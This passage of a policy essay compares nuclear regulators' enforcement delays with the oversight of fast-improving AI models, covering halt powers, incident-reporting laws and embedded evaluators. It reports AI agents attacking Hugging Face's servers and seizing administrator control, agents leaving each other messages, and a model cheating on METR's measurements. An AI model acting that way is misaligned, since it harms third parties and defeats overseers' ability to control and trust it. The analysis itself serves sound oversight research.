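| Fault identified, colour final | 198 days | 255 days or less | about 450 days | 5, plus 33 in the yearly figures |
| Problem identified, penalty | 496 days | too few cases | 1,366 days | 2 |

These ranges probably overstate the typical delay, because most of the cases became well known for being serious or late. The yearly figures correct this bias only for the colour ratings, where 22 of the 33 final letters from 2020 to 2023 met the 255-day goal.

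### 255 days while the models improve

A reactor changes little while the NRC grades a finding, but an AI company will probably have built something more capable in the meantime. METR tracks this with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

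growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. Its original set of tasks had given an estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's estimate in June was roughly four months.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (Peach Bottom order) | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
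| 56 days (San Onofre letter) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 198 days (Browns Ferry colour) | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 255 days (NRC goal) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 449 days (Arkansas Nuclear One colour) | 4.3 | 13 | 33 |

If a regulator met the NRC's goal, the length of tasks the best models can handle would grow four to seven times between the start of the count and the grade, on the two faster estimates. With a one-week order, it would hardly grow.

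The inputs are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times its central estimate. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and the trend shifts somewhat with the mix of tasks. Measurement has since become harder. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

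Growth may have sped up since these estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. If the doubling time for task length also halved, from four months to two, task length would grow about 18-fold in 255 days. That is a big assumption, because METR measured performance on a benchmark index of well-defined tasks, and the four-month figure may already include some of the speed-up.

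Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. An agency that saw only released models would therefore underestimate the consequences of its delays.

Naam makes the opposing case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the METR trend predicted. If he is right, the first column of the table may be more accurate than the last. Either way, the multiples measure task length, and a model that can do tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous.

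### A grade for a model that has been replaced

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. If an evaluator had identified a serious fault in it that day and everyone had met the NRC's timing goals, the exit meeting would have come by 5 June, the preliminary letter by 20 July and the final grade by 18 October. Claude Opus 5 was out by 24 July and Opus 5.5 by 22 September, so the final grade would have applied to a model Anthropic had already superseded twice.

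One outside review has already followed a similar course. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after that date. METR began its work at Anthropic on day 28, finished on day 106 and published a week later, so most of the time went on the assessment. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both came out before the review.

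Some late findings would still be useful. An AI company's equivalent of a performance deficiency might be a failure to monitor tests or to isolate them from the internet. That failure can carry over from one model to the next, just as a poor maintenance programme can continue after a pump is replaced. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A grade that arrives after 255 days could therefore be a reasonable basis for deciding how closely to watch a company, but a very poor one for deciding whether to switch off a particular model.

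### A week, or a few hours, against a three-day attack

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July. The next table shows when each of the NRC's instruments, and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, would have taken effect. One column counts from the attack, and the other from the end of May, by which time an OpenAI team had seen the warning signs.

| Instrument | Time taken | Clock starts 11 July | Clock starts 31 May |
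|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert rule | 30 minutes | 11 July | 31 May |
| Licence limit for a reactor leak | 36 hours | 12 or 13 July | 1 or 2 June |
| Order, as at Peach Bottom | 9 days | 20 July | 9 June |
| Letter, as at San Onofre | 56 days | 5 September | 26 July |
| Final grade, on the NRC's goal | 255 days | 23 March 2027 | 10 February 2027 |

If the delay is counted from the start of the attack, even the fastest order in the NRC's record would have come a week after the agents finished. The 36-hour limit would have cut the attack short, but the agents gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, and only the 30-minute rule is faster than that.

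The order does much better if the nine days start from the warning at the end of May, because it would then have stopped the tests 32 days before the attack. The evidence at that point was arguably of the same kind as at Peach Bottom, showing signs of lost control but no accident. It is doubtful that any official would have acted on this evidence in May, since nobody outside had been harmed or knew about it.

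The blocked valve at Browns Ferry showed that an automatic limit does nothing until someone notices the fault. OpenAI noticed the July attack on its eighth day. By then, the 30-minute rule would have had little left to stop at Hugging Face, although the agents were still active in OpenAI's own network. So for a short attack, a company gains more by cutting its detection time from eight days to four than by cutting its decision time from an hour to a minute.

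### Where reactors and AI models differ

The comparison understates the difficulty of regulating AI in at least one respect. The NRC can work to a 255-day timeline partly because it and its licensees accept the same kind of risk model, with numerical thresholds for each colour. AI has nothing comparable. Anthropic's early warning threshold concerns whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research, and well-informed people can disagree about what "dramatically" means. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed such a threshold. Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its July models.

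The NRC also struggles with kinds of fault it has not graded before, such as the cyber security case at Davis-Besse. In a new AI regulator's first few years, nearly every serious finding would be the first of its kind. If the regulator copied the NRC's procedure, it would probably take longer than 255 days, at least at first.

Stopping a hosted model is physically simpler than stopping a reactor. The company runs the model on computers it controls or rents, so it can refuse further requests. It has no heat to keep removing afterwards, and it can restart the model in minutes. When US export controls restricted two of Anthropic's models, the company halted access on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Customers still suffer, and a sudden halt could do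 more harm as more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the model.

None of this helps if the company has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy them and run the model on their own machines, so an order to the developer would prevent further releases but would not recall existing copies. A halt is therefore useful only before publication, whereas the NRC can still inspect a reactor the following year because it stays on its site.

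Present practice leaves little time for that. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access for capability testing for 10 business days, or about 14 calendar days. Under the NRC's goals, inspectors would not have reached their exit meeting by then. But holding every model for 255 days would be severe and would often delay harmless ones. A regulator would need a quicker test to decide which models to hold, much as the NRC makes a separate, rapid estimate of risk when something happens at a plant.

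### False alarms

An official who acts quickly, on early evidence, will be wrong more often. Even after months of analysis, a quarter of the findings that the NRC first thought might be greater than Green, and that it settled from 2020 to 2022, ended no higher than Green. A monitor that has to judge an AI agent in minutes will surely be wrong more often than that.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much each one costs. Assume that a halt prevents the harm entirely and costs the same whether or not the danger is real. It is then worth making if:

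chance that the danger is real > cost of the halt ÷ harm prevented

Suppose the harm would be as bad as losing 1,000 days of operation. A two-week pause is then worth making if the chance of harm is above 1.4%. A 757-day shutdown, the time Peach Bottom waited between the order and the first permission to restart, is worth making only if the chance is above about 76%. The 1,000 days is an invented figure, but the ratio between the two thresholds does not depend on it. An official who knows that a halt will last two weeks rather than 757 days can order it when the chance of harm is 54 times lower.

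This is a reason to make AI halts short by default and to require a new decision to extend them. But a short halt can expire before anyone has understood the problem, especially if the company decides when to resume, as OpenAI did after both its pauses.

A false alarm also disrupts more work when the halt covers more agents. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one agent run in 10,000 and a company makes 100,000 runs a day. Stopping only the flagged runs would lose the company ten runs a day, but stopping all its agents at each alert would interrupt them ten times a day, and staff would soon start ignoring the monitor. A reactor's technical specifications deal with this by setting different time limits for different pieces of equipment. Similar rules for AI could stop a single run within minutes, stop a group of related runs if several alerts come together, and leave the decision on a company-wide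 halt to a named person.

### Who can order a halt

California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for companies to report serious AI incidents, and those deadlines are much shorter than the NRC's goals.

| Law | Time to report | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
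| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | none; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | none; the state can seek fines |

Like the NRC's count, these reporting deadlines start running only once someone knows about the problem. OpenAI would have met all of them after the Hugging Face attack, since it told the public a day after realising what its agents had done. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline for the Australian Medicare portal incident, if the law covered it, because it waited at least ten days after discovering the incident to report it. The deadlines would not have applied to the 44 days or more that passed before the company noticed.

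The definitions are also narrow. California's law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people, incidents that cause catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack that steals credentials from another company could fall outside these categories.

Only the European Commission has a standing power, written for AI, to take a model off the market. The law allows this where "necessary and appropriate", a flexible standard, but sets no deadline for a decision. In practice the Commission has begun by asking questions. The power would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

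California has to persuade a judge to order changes at OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, 128 days after the attack began. His office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state relies on public nuisance and its Unfair Competition Law, and Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

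Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state is seeking a fine of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. An order requiring changes would matter more, but if the court grants one, it will probably come long after the July models have gone out of use.

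No government ordered a halt over the agent incidents, but the United States had forced one the month before. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The government used export control law, which governs who may receive a technology. The suspension shows that a government can stop a hosted model if it has some legal hold over the company. But that law wasn't designed to judge whether a model is safe, and it has no equivalent of the NRC's written allegations and quick hearing on whether an order should stay in force.

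Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, but its members had several proposals:

- A bipartisan House bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes it).
- The FRONTIER Act, by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced AI.
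- Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Anthropic's own draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and would bar every other department and agency from doing so.

Anthropic's draft is the most specific about evidence. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Under that standard, an official in May 2026 would have had to foresee harm on that scale from agents leaving each other messages. The NRC needs only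 "adequate evidence" of a "potentially hazardous condition".

A good reason for a high standard is that a judge gives the company some protection against an agency acting out of political hostility. That is a real concern for Anthropic, which the Trump administration banned from the Pentagon in February. But Anthropic would also be subject to the law it is drafting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

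The one deadline in Anthropic's draft requires an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Like the NRC's old 90-day goal, this deadline leaves out the months of analysis that come first. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days. If an evaluator spent that long on an assessment and warned the government three days after finishing, the deadline would have covered less than 4% of the total time.

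### Evaluators inside the companies

People already on site are best placed to start the clock early. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

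Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish on risks and incidents without prior approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data and details of model design. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

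Those terms followed a dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. The new terms are better than those for METR's review of the July models, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its wider conclusions about the pace of research. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors move faster, which is a serious reason, but readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

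OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests.

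In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

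Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined.

The restrictions on conversation may matter most for speed. An outsider who could read the messages of both the OpenAI team that saw the agents misbehave in May and the team that handled the July outage might have connected the two events. An outsider who needed permission for each conversation probably would not have known whom to ask. As at Davis-Besse, having an inspector on site is not enough if what the inspector sees does not reach someone who can act on it.

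Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The argument is persuasive because a model intended only for research, as most of the July agents were, may never have a final version for outsiders to test. METR's assignment at OpenAI should help, because it covers the largest reinforcement learning run to date and includes records from the company's monitors. But METR is reviewing only one run, and OpenAI's incidents have come from several.

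Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a run. A resident inspector at a reactor cannot personally order a shutdown either. But if the inspector tells the operators that a pump has failed, the licence may require them to repair it or shut down within hours. The inspector can also call the regional office, which can begin work on an order. An embedded evaluator can tell the company, which may do nothing, and can publish the finding later. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions.

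A company could change this without waiting for Congress. It could agree that a written warning from an evaluator pauses the run it concerns after, say, 24 hours, unless a named executive replies in writing with reasons. It could also agree that the evaluator may publish both documents. The pause would be short and narrow enough to limit the damage from a false alarm, and an evaluator who raised too many would lose credibility. The executive could still overrule a correct warning, as NRC managers in effect did when they dropped the order at Davis-Besse, but there would be a record of who decided and why.

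Overruled evaluators would then need an outside body to contact. Anthropic's draft bill would let them go to the Commerce Department, but only after they had completed an assessment and found an imminent risk on the scale of $1 billion or 50 casualties. What OpenAI's staff saw in May would not have met either condition.
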